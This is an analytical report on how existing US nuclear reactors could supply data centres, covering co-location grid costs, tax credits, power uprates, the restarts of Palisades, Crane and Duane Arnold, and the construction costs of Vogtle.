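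Co-location also raises a dispute over who pays for the grid's wires, whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity they carry. For example, a grid that costs $1 billion a year and serves a combined peak demand of 10 GW costs its customers $100 per kilowatt. If a 1 GW campus joins and pays its share, the cost falls to $91 per kilowatt for everyone, but if it co-locates and pays nothing, the other customers keep paying $100. In its complaint about Susquehanna, Exelon treats the missing contribution as a cost shifted to other customers, while Talen's view is that those customers lose nothing they had before.

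Exelon has the better argument if the campus uses the grid in any way, and FERC found that co-located loads might. These loads could benefit from *regulation*, the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand in balance, and from *black start*, the ability to restart the system after a blackout. Without new rules, households and other customers could pay the whole cost of these services. FERC's new services address much of this problem, but one commissioner, Judy Chang, warned in June that some costs could still shift to other customers.

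### Whether the contracts keep reactors open

Constellation argues that its deal with Google gives existing plants the certain revenue they need to stay economically viable. Closures are a real risk in principle. Owners closed thirteen US reactors between 2013 and 2022, several of them because electricity had become too cheap to cover their costs, though three of the thirteen now have restart plans. But Congress has since given existing reactors a safety net. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created a production tax credit for the electricity they sell from 2024 to 2032. For owners that meet its wage rules, and before adjustments for inflation, the credit per MWh is:

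credit = $15 − 0.8 × (revenue per MWh − $25)

The credit cannot exceed $15 or fall below zero. It shrinks as a plant's revenue from energy and capacity grows.

| Revenue per MWh | Tax credit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $15.00 | $35.00 |
| $25.00 | $15.00 | $40.00 |
| $35.00 | $7.00 | $42.00 |
| $43.75 | $0 | $43.75 |
| $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |

The Nuclear Energy Institute puts the fleet's average generating cost in 2023 at about $32 per MWh, including fuel, staff and capital spending. With the tax credit, an average plant would therefore cover its costs even if the market paid it only $20 per MWh. Plants with a single reactor spread their staff and security costs over less output, so their costs are roughly $10 per MWh higher. With the credit, they would come close to breaking even at market revenues of $25 to $35. The credit is worth somewhat more than the same amount of market revenue,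 because it reduces the owner's tax bill and is not itself taxable income.

PJM's capacity payments to reactors have also risen, from about $1 per MWh in 2024/25 to $11 in 2025/26. The next two auctions cleared higher still, at about $329 and $333 per MW per day. A PJM reactor that earned $35 per MWh for its energy in 2025/26 would have received about $46 in total, which is too much to qualify for the tax credit and about $14 more than the average plant's cost. Amazon's implied price of $70 to $80 per MWh at Susquehanna is far above what an ordinary two-reactor plant needs to stay open.

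The argument is more convincing for Clinton. It has one reactor, and its owner announced in 2016 that it would close the plant after years of losses. Illinois then created a subsidy that kept it running. The subsidy ends in mid-2027, when Meta's contract begins. Perry and Davis-Besse also have one reactor each, and their former owner announced in 2018 that it would close them. It reversed the decision after Ohio passed a subsidy in 2019. But Ohio repealed that subsidy in 2021, before the federal credit existed, and both plants kept running, so an owner's warning of closure is weak evidence that a plant will close.

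These three plants supply about 3.3 GW of the 9.2 GW of existing output in the contracts. Even at these plants, the tax credit offers considerable protection until the end of 2032, so the contracts matter most after that. Owners have to decide years ahead whether to renew a licence or replace large components, and a buyer committed into the 2040s makes those investments easier to justify. Meta's contract at Clinton runs to 2047, the year the plant's renewed licence expires. Amazon's agreement with Constellation at Calvert Cliffs, where the current licences expire in 2034 and 2036, is meant to extend the plant's life and add 190 MW. According to Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, that agreement and Google's deal together support almost 1.1 GW of added nuclear capacity. Amazon's contract at Susquehanna ends in 2042, when the first reactor's current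 licence expires, so it does not commit Amazon to paying for any years added by a renewal.

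## Raising the output of operating reactors

An owner can get more electricity from a running reactor by producing more heat in the core or by turning more of the same heat into electricity. US reactors convert only about a third of their heat, and the rest leaves the plant as waste heat. In a reactor that produces 3,600 MW of heat and 1,200 MW of electricity, raising the heat by 10% adds 120 MW of electricity if the efficiency stays the same. A better turbine that raises the efficiency from 33.3% to 34.3% adds 36 MW without extra heat.

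To get more heat from a reactor, a utility typically loads slightly more enriched uranium or replaces a larger share of the fuel at each refuelling, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*. The core then produces more steam, so the pipes, pumps, valves and heat exchangers have to handle a larger flow, and the generator and transformers have to handle more electrical power. The reactor's licence limits its heat output, so the owner also needs the NRC's approval. Installing only a more efficient turbine does not require a higher limit, because the heat output stays the same.

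### The NRC's three classes

The NRC sorts uprates by how much they raise a reactor's heat output. The review times below are from *New plant from old* (Nuclear Engineering International, about 2005).

| Class | Increase in heat | What the owner changes | Review time, about 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | under 2% | Meters for the flow of feedwater | 6–8 months |
| Stretch | typically 2–7% | Instrument settings, no major equipment | 12–16 months |
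| Extended | more than a stretch uprate, up to 20% | High-pressure turbine, condensate pumps, main generator, transformers | 12–16 months |

A measurement uncertainty recapture uprate lets a reactor run at higher power by reducing the margin kept for measurement error. Operators calculate a reactor's heat output from the flow of feedwater, the water that becomes steam. Safety analyses traditionally assumed that the true power could be 2% above the reading. If a better meter cuts the possible error to 0.3%, the owner can run the reactor 1.7% higher without exceeding the power level already analysed. Grand Gulf in Mississippi received a 1.7% uprate in 2002, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It added 65 MW of heat, or a little over 20 MW of electricity.

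Stretch uprates use spare capacity that the plant's designers built in. Seabrook in New Hampshire gained 5.2% this way in 2005. Extended uprates go beyond what the original equipment can handle, so they cost far more and take longer to prepare.

Uprate reviews should now be quicker. The 2026 NRC conference session *TH21 Powering Up* describes new targets for review times, well below the agency's historical averages. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* gives the proposed review time for an extended uprate as 12 months.

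An approved uprate has to wait for a refuelling outage, when workers can load the new fuel and open the turbine. If the licence or a new turbine rotor arrives just after an outage, the owner usually waits 18 to 24 months for the next one, because an extra shutdown is expensive. Stopping a 1,100 MW reactor for 30 days loses 792,000 MWh, which an 80 MW uprate would take more than 400 days at full power to make up.

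### Past gains and what remains

By January 2022 the NRC had approved 171 uprates, which added about 8 GW of electrical capacity, more than seven AP1000 reactors could supply. That figure is almost exactly a third of the 24,089 MW of added heat, so it looks like a standard conversion rather than a measurement of the plants' extra output. Some of the capacity is no longer available because owners have closed several of the uprated reactors, including Indian Point 2 and 3 in New York.

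Uprates then almost stopped. The NRC counted 172 uprates in 2026, only one more than four years earlier. The agency says 6 GW of the added capacity came in the past two decades, but that seems too high. Nuclear Engineering International had counted 4.2 GW by about 2005, which leaves less than 4 GW since then.

Current estimates of the remaining potential are mostly between 2 and 2.5 GW:

- **Nuclear Energy Institute.** In *Is the NRC Ready to Meet the Moment?*, the institute estimated from a survey of its members that planned uprates could add over 2 GW in a decade.
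- **NRC.** The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 32 reactors and about 2.4 GW, with applications due between 2026 and 2032. Twenty of the 32 are extended uprates. The total depends on what owners choose to report, and it leaves out turbine improvements that need no extra heat.
- **Department of Energy.** The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026) puts the capacity identified so far at 94% of a 5 GW goal, or 4.7 GW. That includes restarts. If the department counts all three closed reactors with restart plans, which total about 2.2 GW, some 2.5 GW is left for uprates.

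These figures are similar partly because they all depend on owners' plans, which change with the price of electricity. Exelon, which then owned Constellation's reactors, cancelled extended uprates at LaSalle and Limerick in 2013, when power was cheap. Both plants are on Constellation's list again. Estimates can also be too low. Around 2005, industry observers expected 1 to 2 GW beyond the 1 GW then under application, but the NRC went on to approve nearly 4 GW.

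The largest increase the NRC has approved is 20%, which gives a rough upper limit for the fleet. Without past uprates, today's 97 GW fleet would total about 90 GW. If every reactor could reach 120% of its original output, the total would be 108 GW, or 11 GW more than now. Many reactors could not go that far, and owners have announced plans for only a fraction of the 11 GW. Still, according to Power Magazine, a 2026 Nuclear Energy Institute survey found uprate activity at 29 plants, which is more than half of the plants in the country.

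### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

Large electricity buyers have signed contracts that support about 1.7 GW of uprates.

| Buyer | Plants (owner) | Added capacity (MW) | Published dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 11 reactors at six plants (Constellation) | 890 | first by 2028, all before the end of 2032 |
| Meta | Perry, Davis-Besse and a third plant (Vistra) | 433 | – |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs (Constellation) | 190 | 2030 to 2032 |
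| Google | Vogtle and Hatch (Georgia Power) | 96 | – |
| Meta | Clinton (Constellation) | 30 | – |
| Walmart | Dresden (Constellation) | 30 | contract terms start in 2029 and 2030 |
| **Total** | | **1,669** | |

The end date for Google's Constellation uprates comes from *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, by Google's head of energy (Corio, 2026). The dates for Calvert Cliffs are less certain because they come from an automated news summary, AiSeek's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5 billion for uprates* (2026). The 96 MW in Georgia is only Georgia Power's share of the increase at the two plants, which it co-owns, so the full increase should be larger.

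The 1.7 GW total is new supply, unlike the 2.7 GW of existing output that Google is also buying from Constellation. Colossus 2 alone would need roughly 1.7 GW at full load.

Constellation expects to invest more than $4.3 billion in the uprates for Google, or about $4,800 per kW, well below the cost of the new reactors at Vogtle. If it recovered the money over the 20-year contract at 8% interest, the capital charge would be about $62 per MWh at a 90% capacity factor. Fuel would add to that, but the plants already have their sites and most of their staff.

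The cost for Calvert Cliffs looks very different, about $14,000 per kW. World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026) gives a combined investment of more than $7 billion for the Google and Amazon agreements, and subtracting Google's part leaves roughly $2.7 billion for 190 MW. That money probably also pays for work to keep the plant's existing 1.8 GW running longer, which would make the figure a poor guide to the cost of the uprate alone. The added capacity depends on that longer life, because the plant's current licences expire only a few years after the uprates are due.

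### The federal loan and what it covers

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to help existing reactors add 5 GW through uprates. In March 2026 the department launched the Utility Power Reactor Incremental Scaling Effort (UPRISE) to do this. UPRISE also counts restarts towards the 5 GW, which makes its goal looser than the order's. It aims for 2.5 GW by the end of 2027 and the full amount by 2029. The department can lend up to 80% of an uprate's eligible costs.

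The first target looks out of reach. Palisades and Crane would supply about 1.6 GW if both restarted by the end of 2027, so uprates would have to provide another 0.9 GW by then. Google's first uprate may not arrive until 2028, and no other contract in the table has a published delivery date before 2029.

In October 2026 the department offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion for nearly 1.1 GW of uprates at eight plants: Braidwood, Byron, Clinton, Dresden, LaSalle and Quad Cities in Illinois, Limerick in Pennsylvania and Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The offer is conditional, and Constellation has not made a final decision to go ahead at every plant. Cheaper finance would reduce the cost of the uprates. In the earlier example, lowering the interest rate from 8% to 6% would cut the capital charge from $62 to $53 per MWh.

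Adding this 1.1 GW to the contracts would count most of it twice, because the loan would mostly finance the same work. Constellation's contracts with Google, Amazon, Meta and Walmart total 1,140 MW, and the loan covers the plants named in the Amazon, Meta and Walmart contracts. But Google's agreement includes reactors in New Jersey, where the loan covers none, and the published figures don't divide the loan's 1.1 GW between plants, so that total could include a little capacity that no buyer has contracted for.

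The smaller contracts also appear to be separate from Google's 890 MW. Clinton is outside PJM, where all of Google's Constellation uprates are, and Walmart bought its 30 MW under an earlier contract. Google's 890 MW is easy to confuse with the roughly 890 MW of existing output that Constellation sold under unrelated contracts signed in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

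### When the extra capacity could arrive

None of the companies has published a full year-by-year schedule, but the NRC lists the years in which it expects applications. The earliest delivery dates in the table are estimates based on those years, allowing one year for the review and another for the wait until a suitable outage.

| Application | Reactors | Added capacity (MW) | Earliest operation | Running total (MW) |
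|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 335 | 2028 | 335 |
| 2027 | 16 | 875 | 2029 | 1,210 |
| 2028 | 6 | 635 | 2030 | 1,845 |
| 2029 | 1 | 197 | 2031 | 2,042 |
| 2030 | 4 | 249 | 2032 | 2,291 |
| 2031 | 1 | 66 | 2033 | 2,357 |
| 2032 | 1 | 65 | 2034 | 2,422 |

These totals probably include much of the contracted capacity, so the two should not be added together either. An earlier version of the NRC list shows Constellation applying for extended uprates from late 2026 but does not name the plants.

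Actual delivery will probably be slower, because an extended uprate may need equipment that takes years to make, and its owner may spread the work over more than one outage. Google's forecast also implies slower delivery. Corio expects the company's uprate and restart agreements to provide nearly a quarter of the 5 GW goal, or almost 1,250 MW, by the end of the decade. The restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa accounts for over 600 MW of that, which leaves at most about 650 MW of Google's 986 MW of uprates. The remaining third or more would come in 2031 and 2032.

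### What limits an uprate

More heat in the core reduces the safety margin in an accident. The fuel runs hotter or a larger part of it runs near its limit, and the reactor gives off more heat after a shutdown, which the emergency cooling systems have to remove. The owner must show that the plant would still be safe, and some increases need much more analysis than others. The Nuclear Energy Institute's paper describes conditions under which boiling water reactors can avoid the difficult question of whether fuel would break up and scatter in an accident. These reactors must stay below 122% of their original heat output, keep their existing type of fuel and limit how much energy they extract from it.

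Cooling outside the reactor can also limit output. At an efficiency of one third, generating an extra 100 MW of electricity by producing more heat in the core adds 200 MW of waste heat. The plant is then more likely to have to cut output in summer to meet water temperature limits, so the extra capacity could be unavailable on hot days, when the grid needs it most. Turbine improvements avoid this problem because they convert some of what would be waste heat into electricity.

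The generator, the transformers and the grid connection can each handle a maximum amount of power, and the lowest maximum limits the plant's output. Owners can replace equipment, but each replacement adds to the cost, so the largest technically possible uprate may not be the most profitable. EPRI's *Facilitating Power Uprates at Nuclear Power Plants*, an industry research guide, treats the two as separate questions. Extra output may also need a new grid study or stronger transmission lines. Constellation argues that uprates avoid the connection delays that new plants face, which is plausible for small increases but less certain for 190 MW at one site.

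Plants have already made many of the easier gains in output. The NRC's *Regulations and Guidance for Power Uprates* notes that many of the available stretch uprates already have approval, and only two of the 32 expected applications are for stretch uprates. But a reactor can be uprated more than once. Both reactors at Hatch had measurement uprates in 2003, and Google's agreement with Georgia Power now supports more uprate work there.

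The number of projects is itself a problem. The NRC has approved an average of three or four uprates a year since 1977, but it expects 16 applications in 2027. In 2025 it asked owners for advance notice of their plans so that it would have enough reviewers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Planning a Reactor Power Uprate* (2025). Owners will also compete for the same turbine makers and specialist crews, mostly during the same few weeks of spring and autumn.

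## Restarting closed reactors

A restart brings back hundreds of megawatts at once, on a site that already has a turbine, cooling water and transmission lines. Three closed US reactors have restart plans: Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they would supply 2,255 MW, more than all the uprates that large buyers have contracted for combined. None was generating at the start of December 2026.

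*US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (McDermott, 2026) reports that no commercial reactor is known to have produced electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it. Reactors in Canada, Japan and several other countries have restarted after long shutdowns, as have the TVA reactors that stood idle after 1985. Restarting the last of these, Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, took five years and cost about $1.8 billion. TVA had kept the reactor's operating licence throughout, whereas the owners of the three closed plants gave up their permission to operate and must first get it back.

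### The steps of a restart

1. The owner asks the NRC to restore its authority to operate. An owner that closes a reactor for good certifies that it has stopped operating and removed the fuel. The licence stays in force, but then covers only storing the fuel and dismantling the plant. The NRC had no set procedure for reversing this, so owners request an exemption from the rule and amendments that bring back the old operating limits and emergency plans.
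2. Engineers inspect the plant and repair it. Idle equipment corrodes, and owners tend to postpone expensive repairs once they know that a plant will close.
3. The owner rehires or trains its staff. Control-room operators need a personal NRC licence for the particular plant, and a newcomer typically trains for 18 months to two years.
4. The owner orders fuel, which can take more than a year to enrich and manufacture. It may also reuse partly spent fuel left at the site.
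5. The plant needs the right to send its power over the grid. A closed plant can lose this right, and other generators may since have taken up the room on the lines.
6. Workers lower the fuel assemblies into the reactor vessel one at a time and bolt down the lid.
7. Operators heat the cooling water to its normal temperature and pressure, mostly with heat from the main pumps, and test the safety systems before starting a nuclear reaction.
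8. Operators start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in stages, with more tests at each.

Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told McDermott that restarting a reactor involves a lot to keep track of but is relatively straightforward. Several steps can overlap, so the restart date depends on the slowest one. At Palisades the slowest step has been the repairs, and at Crane it could have been the grid.

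| Reactor (owner) | Capacity (MW) | Closed | Buyer | First target | Latest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades (Holtec) | 805 | May 2022 | Two rural electric cooperatives | End of 2025 | December 2026 at the earliest |
| Crane (Constellation) | 835 | September 2019 | Microsoft, 20 years | 2028 | Late 2027 |
| Duane Arnold (NextEra) | 615 | August 2020 | Google, 25 years | End of 2028 or early 2029 | Early 2029 |

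### Palisades

Entergy closed Palisades after 50 years of operation and left the nuclear power business. It sold the plant to Holtec, which makes nuclear equipment and dismantles closed plants. Holtec had begun limited decommissioning but had done nothing irreversible when Michigan officials encouraged it to reopen the plant. Holtec started the licensing process in late 2023, and the NRC returned the plant to operating status in August 2025.

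The repairs took longer. Palisades is a pressurised water reactor. Hot water from its core flows through thousands of thin tubes in two steam generators and boils separate water around them. A cracked tube can leak radioactive water into the steam. Workers found many cracks and reinforced the tubes from the inside to keep them in use, because plugging them would have reduced the heat the generators could transfer. They also replaced the nozzles through which the control rods enter the reactor and chemically cleaned the cooling system, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel loading under way for Palisades restart, Holtec announces* (2026).

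The Palisades restart date slipped from the end of 2025 to early 2026, according to WSJM's *Palisades nuclear power plant restart delayed*. By January, Holtec thought it would probably reconnect the plant by the end of February, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Holtec submits partial construction permit application for SMRs at Palisades* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026) reported that in July the company had finished the last major projects but still had more than 5,000 individual jobs to do.

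Fuel loading began at the end of August. The core holds 204 fuel assemblies, some of them partly used before the closure. During loading, one assembly tilted after the handling machine set it down and let go. Holtec announced on 21 September that it had stopped work, four days after postponing a share sale that could have raised $750 million to $900 million. Its plan to retrieve the assembly needed an amendment to the plant's licence, according to Moltzen's *Holtec Postponed Its IPO* (2026).

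The NRC allowed the retrieval in October. Combs (2026) reported in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* that the restart was going ahead at that point despite findings about the plant's work environment. In nuclear regulation, this term usually refers to whether staff feel free to report safety problems. That matters a great deal on a late project with thousands of jobs to check, because managers depend on workers to speak up.

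Holtec recovered the assembly with a machine that engineers designed and built in two weeks. On 30 November, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor's lid was on. In cold shutdown, the cooling water is below 93°C and at atmospheric pressure. Loading had taken up to three months, compared with an average of 37 days for an entire refuelling outage at an operating reactor.

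Heating, testing and start-up remain. In late October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright forecast restart dates ranging from late November to the end of the year, while Holtec gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright's Forecast* (2026). A later Axios Pro report, cited in Voltgrid News' *Holtec Reportedly Eyes December Restart of 805 MWe Palisades Plant* (2026), said the company expected to generate power as soon as December. Holtec's contracts require the plant to be in service by March 2027. Holtec can still meet that deadline, but another problem as large as the tilted assembly would use up most of the remaining time.

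According to the American Nuclear Society's *Will Palisades be the "comeback kid"?*, two cooperatives are buying all of Palisades' output: Wolverine Power Cooperative is taking 435 MW for rural Michigan, and Hoosier Energy 370 MW for Indiana and Illinois. None of it is going directly to a data centre, but the plant can still help data centres by adding supply to a grid they share with the cooperatives.

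### Crane

Crane is the reactor at Three Mile Island that survived the 1979 accident, which destroyed its neighbour. It ran until 2019, when Exelon closed it because it was losing money. In September 2024 Constellation, by then a separate company, announced that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart the reactor and sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. It later moved the target restart date from 2028 to 2027. One advantage over Palisades is that Crane's steam generators were only about ten years old when it closed.

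The grid was a bigger obstacle. PJM agreed to reconnect Crane from 2027 but found that the transmission upgrades needed to deliver all of its power could take until after 2030. Constellation's solution was to use the *capacity interconnection rights* of another of its plants. These rights entitle a generator to deliver a set amount of power when the system is under stress, and to earn PJM's capacity payments.

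The rights came from two 380 MW units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia, which can burn gas or oil. Constellation had planned to close them in 2025, but the Department of Energy ordered that they stay available. PJM's rules would have prevented the transfer, but FERC granted Constellation's request for a waiver on 1 June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The Eddystone units can keep generating but can no longer sell capacity.

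The 760 MW of rights cover about nine tenths of Crane's output. FERC found only that the transfer could "potentially" let the plant run at full output before the end of 2030, so some limits may remain when it reopens. Once the Eddystone units close, the PJM region will have replaced 760 MW of old capacity with 835 MW of nuclear capacity, a gain of only 75 MW. But Crane will produce far more electricity over a year, because old units like Eddystone's run mainly when demand is high.

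The licence is the main remaining uncertainty. In September the NRC concluded that a restart would have no significant environmental impact, so Constellation does not need a longer environmental study. To operate the reactor, it still needs an exemption and three licence amendments. All four were undecided on 28 September, when World Nuclear News published *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). At that time, Constellation described the project as ahead of schedule. *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the company said in June it could start generating by late 2027 if the NRC approved.

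### Duane Arnold

The Duane Arnold plant was due to close in October 2020 because its main customer had found cheaper electricity, including wind power, a switch expected to save Iowa customers $300 million. A windstorm damaged the plant's cooling towers that August, and its owner, NextEra, did not restart it afterwards. In October 2025, Google signed a 25-year contract for the plant's output. NextEra Energy (2025) aims to have it fully operational by the first quarter of 2029.

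NextEra agreed to take over the minority stakes of the plant's other owners, two Iowa cooperatives, in exchange for assuming their share of the eventual cost of dismantling the plant, S&P Global reported. One of the cooperatives, Central Iowa Power Cooperative, plans to buy the output that Google does not take, on the same terms as Google. NextEra also asked FERC in July 2025 to let it reclaim the plant's grid connection rights, according to E&E News' *Google, NextEra strike deal to restart Iowa nuclear plant*.

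NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, told McDermott that residential customers in Iowa would pay none of the costs. That is a fair claim about the power that Google buys, but the cooperative's members include households, which will pay for the rest through their electricity bills.

The federal government agreed in September to lend $1.9 billion towards the restart, according to *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026). The loan was the last financing the project needed, according to Billingham (*U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold*, 2026). NextEra still needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval to operate the plant.

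Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that public money for restarts should go towards safety. Most US plants date from 1970 to 1990, and their designers planned for the natural disasters of that period, but climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. The 2020 storm at Duane Arnold gives his argument some support, although it mainly damaged equipment outside the reactor building.

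### Cost and lead time

The three projects' costs are hard to compare because only Constellation's figure is an estimate for the whole project. For the other two, the federal loan gives a rough minimum. These loans can cover at most 80% of eligible costs, so an owner that borrows the full $1.9 billion must spend at least $1.9 billion ÷ 0.8, or about $2.4 billion.

| Reactor | Basis | Cost ($ billion) | Cost per kW |
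|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Constellation's 2024 estimate | 1.6 | $1,900 |
| Palisades | Minimum implied by a $1.52 billion loan | 1.9 | $2,400 |
| Duane Arnold | Minimum implied by a $1.9 billion loan | 2.4 | $3,900 |

The two minimums hold only if the owners draw their loans in full. The Department of Energy pays out the loans as work proceeds, and had released $491 million to Holtec by the sixth instalment, according to its *DOE Approves Sixth Loan Disbursement to Restart the Palisades Nuclear Plant*. Palisades could also cost much more than the minimum, because Holtec has had to pay staff and contractors for an extra year. Duane Arnold looks expensive partly because much of the work, such as licensing and training, costs about the same for a 615 MW reactor as for a larger one.

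Even $3,900 per kW is less than the $4,800 that Constellation expects to spend on Google's uprates. But the owner of a restarted plant also has to pay a whole workforce. At 8% interest over 20 years, Crane's $1,900 per kW comes to about $25 per MWh. Adding roughly $42 for the running costs of a single-reactor plant gives $67. The same calculation for Duane Arnold over its 25-year contract gives $88 or more. Both figures exclude profit and tax.

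The current licences expire well before the contracts end. Palisades' licence expires in March 2031, little more than four years after the earliest possible restart, and those of Crane and Duane Arnold expire in 2034. If Constellation had to recover its investment before then, the capital charge at Crane would double to about $50 per MWh. All three projects therefore depend on another renewal. Holtec has told the NRC it will seek one to 2051 for Palisades, and Constellation wants to run Crane until 2054.

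Palisades has received the most public support, more than $3.1 billion by Bridge Michigan's count, or almost $3,900 per kW. The total includes $1.3 billion in grants to help the two cooperatives buy the electricity, so it does not measure construction cost. Those grants are worth about $10 per MWh when spread over 20 years of output.

Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects to the federal loans, arguing that the projects are low-risk and buyers already want the power. Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, thinks they are a good way to get needed electricity. Spencer's argument is strongest for Crane, because Constellation committed to the restart in 2024, a year before it received its $1 billion loan. It is much weaker for Palisades, which has no technology company backing it and has not proved to be low-risk.

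Restarting a reactor takes slightly longer than building a data centre. Crane is scheduled to begin operating a little over three years after the Microsoft contract, and Duane Arnold about the same length of time after the Google contract. Palisades was supposed to take two years from the start of licensing and will have taken at least three. The amount of power is a bigger limitation than the wait. Crane and Duane Arnold would together supply 1,450 MW, slightly less than Colossus 2 alone would need at full load.

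### Why few other reactors could follow

The ten other US reactors that closed between 2013 and 2022 had a combined capacity of about 8 GW, but none is a good candidate for restarting.

| Reactor | Capacity (MW, approximate) | Closed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal River 3, Florida | 860 | 2013 | Containment building cracked during repairs in 2009; dismantling well advanced |
| Kewaunee, Wisconsin | 560 | 2013 | Dismantling under way |
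| San Onofre 2 and 3, California | 2,150 | 2013 | Replacement steam generators failed; dismantling since 2020 |
| Vermont Yankee, Vermont | 620 | 2014 | Reactor vessel and most buildings gone |
| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | 480 | 2016 | Reactor vessel gone; dismantling near its end |
| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 620 | 2018 | In the last phase of decommissioning |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | 680 | 2019 | Dismantling under way |
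| Indian Point 2 and 3, New York | 2,060 | 2020 and 2021 | Workers have cut up parts from inside the reactors |

Whether a closed reactor can restart depends mostly on what its owner did after closing it. US rules allow up to 60 years for decommissioning, so an owner can leave a reactor standing while its radioactivity declines. The owners of Crane and Duane Arnold chose to wait, which happened to keep a restart possible. Most of the other plants went to specialist companies that dismantle them promptly and soon remove parts that are very hard to replace. An owner can buy new pumps and turbines, but the reactor vessel is a thick steel forging at the centre of a radioactive building, and replacing it would be more like building a new plant than repairing an old one.

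Oyster Creek's decommissioning is too far along for a restart. In July 2026 the NRC approved the plant's licence termination plan, which sets out the final clean-up before the agency ends the licence. Holtec, which owns the site, wants to put new small reactors there by 2036 (Patel, 2026, *Holtec Targets 2036 for 1.36-GW SMR-300 Project at Oyster Creek*). Indian Point is the most attractive of the other closed plants because it is large and close to New York City, but its owner would have to rebuild the inside of both reactors.

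Reactors that closed earlier offer even less. Their owners have demolished Maine Yankee, Trojan in Oregon and the two units at Zion in Illinois. Millstone 1 in Connecticut is still standing, but it last ran in 1995. Completing the two unfinished reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina would be a construction project rather than a restart.

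## Vogtle and V.C. Summer: the record of recent US construction

Uprates and restarts can add only a few gigawatts, so any larger increase in nuclear output needs new reactors. In 2013 US utilities started building four AP1000s, the first new reactors begun in the country in decades. The two at Vogtle in Georgia entered service about seven years late and cost two and a half times the original estimate. The owners of the two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned construction in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

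### How Vogtle 3 and 4 took 17 years

Vogtle already had two reactors from the 1980s. In August 2006, Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, applied for a permit to put two more on the site. Its sister company Georgia Power owns 45.7% of the new units, and three cooperative and municipal power suppliers own the rest.

In 2008 Southern Nuclear applied for the main licence, and the owners signed a construction contract with a group led by Westinghouse. The contract mostly fixed the price, so the contractors would bear most of any overrun. Georgia's utility regulator approved the project in 2009. The NRC issued the licence in February 2012, and workers poured the first structural concrete for unit 3 in March 2013.

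The contractors kept changing. The engineering company CB&I bought Shaw, Westinghouse's construction partner, in 2013. Westinghouse bought CB&I's nuclear construction business at the end of 2015 and hired Fluor to manage the workers. Losses at Vogtle and V.C. Summer then pushed Westinghouse into bankruptcy in March 2017. Southern Nuclear took over Vogtle and hired Bechtel to run construction. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, had guaranteed the Vogtle contract and paid the plant's owners about $3.6 billion to be released from the guarantee.

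In January 2018 the state regulator let the project continue, with new target dates of November 2021 and November 2022. The owners missed both.

| Step | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Application for a site permit | August 2006 | August 2006 |
| Application for the main licence | March 2008 | March 2008 |
| Licence | February 2012 | February 2012 |
| First structural concrete | 12 March 2013 | 19 November 2013 |
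| Start of fuel loading | October 2022 | August 2023 |
| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 |
| Original target | April 2016 | April 2017 |
| **Construction time** | 10 years 5 months | 10 years 5 months |
| **Lead time from the first application** | 17 years | 17 years 8 months |

The original targets, as given in the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), implied a lead time of about ten years. Nearly all of the delay came after first concrete. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 schedule that allowed 42 months from first concrete to commercial operation. When workers poured the first concrete for Vogtle Unit 3, only 37 months remained before its original target, so the unit was probably already some months late. It entered commercial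 operation 125 months after that pour.

### What the published totals include

Published costs for Vogtle differ mostly because some leave out financing and some leave out the work that Toshiba's $3.6 billion paid for. The table uses a combined net capacity of 2,234 MW for the two units.

| What the figure covers | $ billion | $ per kW |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate without financing | 10 | 4,500 |
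| Original estimate, probably with financing | 14 | 6,300 |
| Construction, after subtracting Toshiba's payment | 21.1 | 9,400 |
| All construction (the overnight cost) | 24.7 | 11,100 |
| Construction and financing, after subtracting Toshiba's payment | 31 | 13,900 |
| All construction and financing | 35 | 15,700 |

Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024) gives both the $14 billion estimate and a final cost of "more than $30 billion". The figures of $10 billion and $21.1 billion come from engineers who monitored the project for the Georgia Public Service Commission. Both figures exclude financing and cover all the owners' shares. Toshiba's money paid for work on the plant, so it belongs in the plant's cost even though the owners did not have to provide it.

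Spangler and colleagues describe the $31 billion as excluding financing, which is almost certainly a mistake. If it did, the overnight cost would be nearly $14,000 per kW before counting Toshiba's payment, yet they give $11,000 in the same study. Financing better explains the $10 billion gap between the monitors' figure and the $31 billion.

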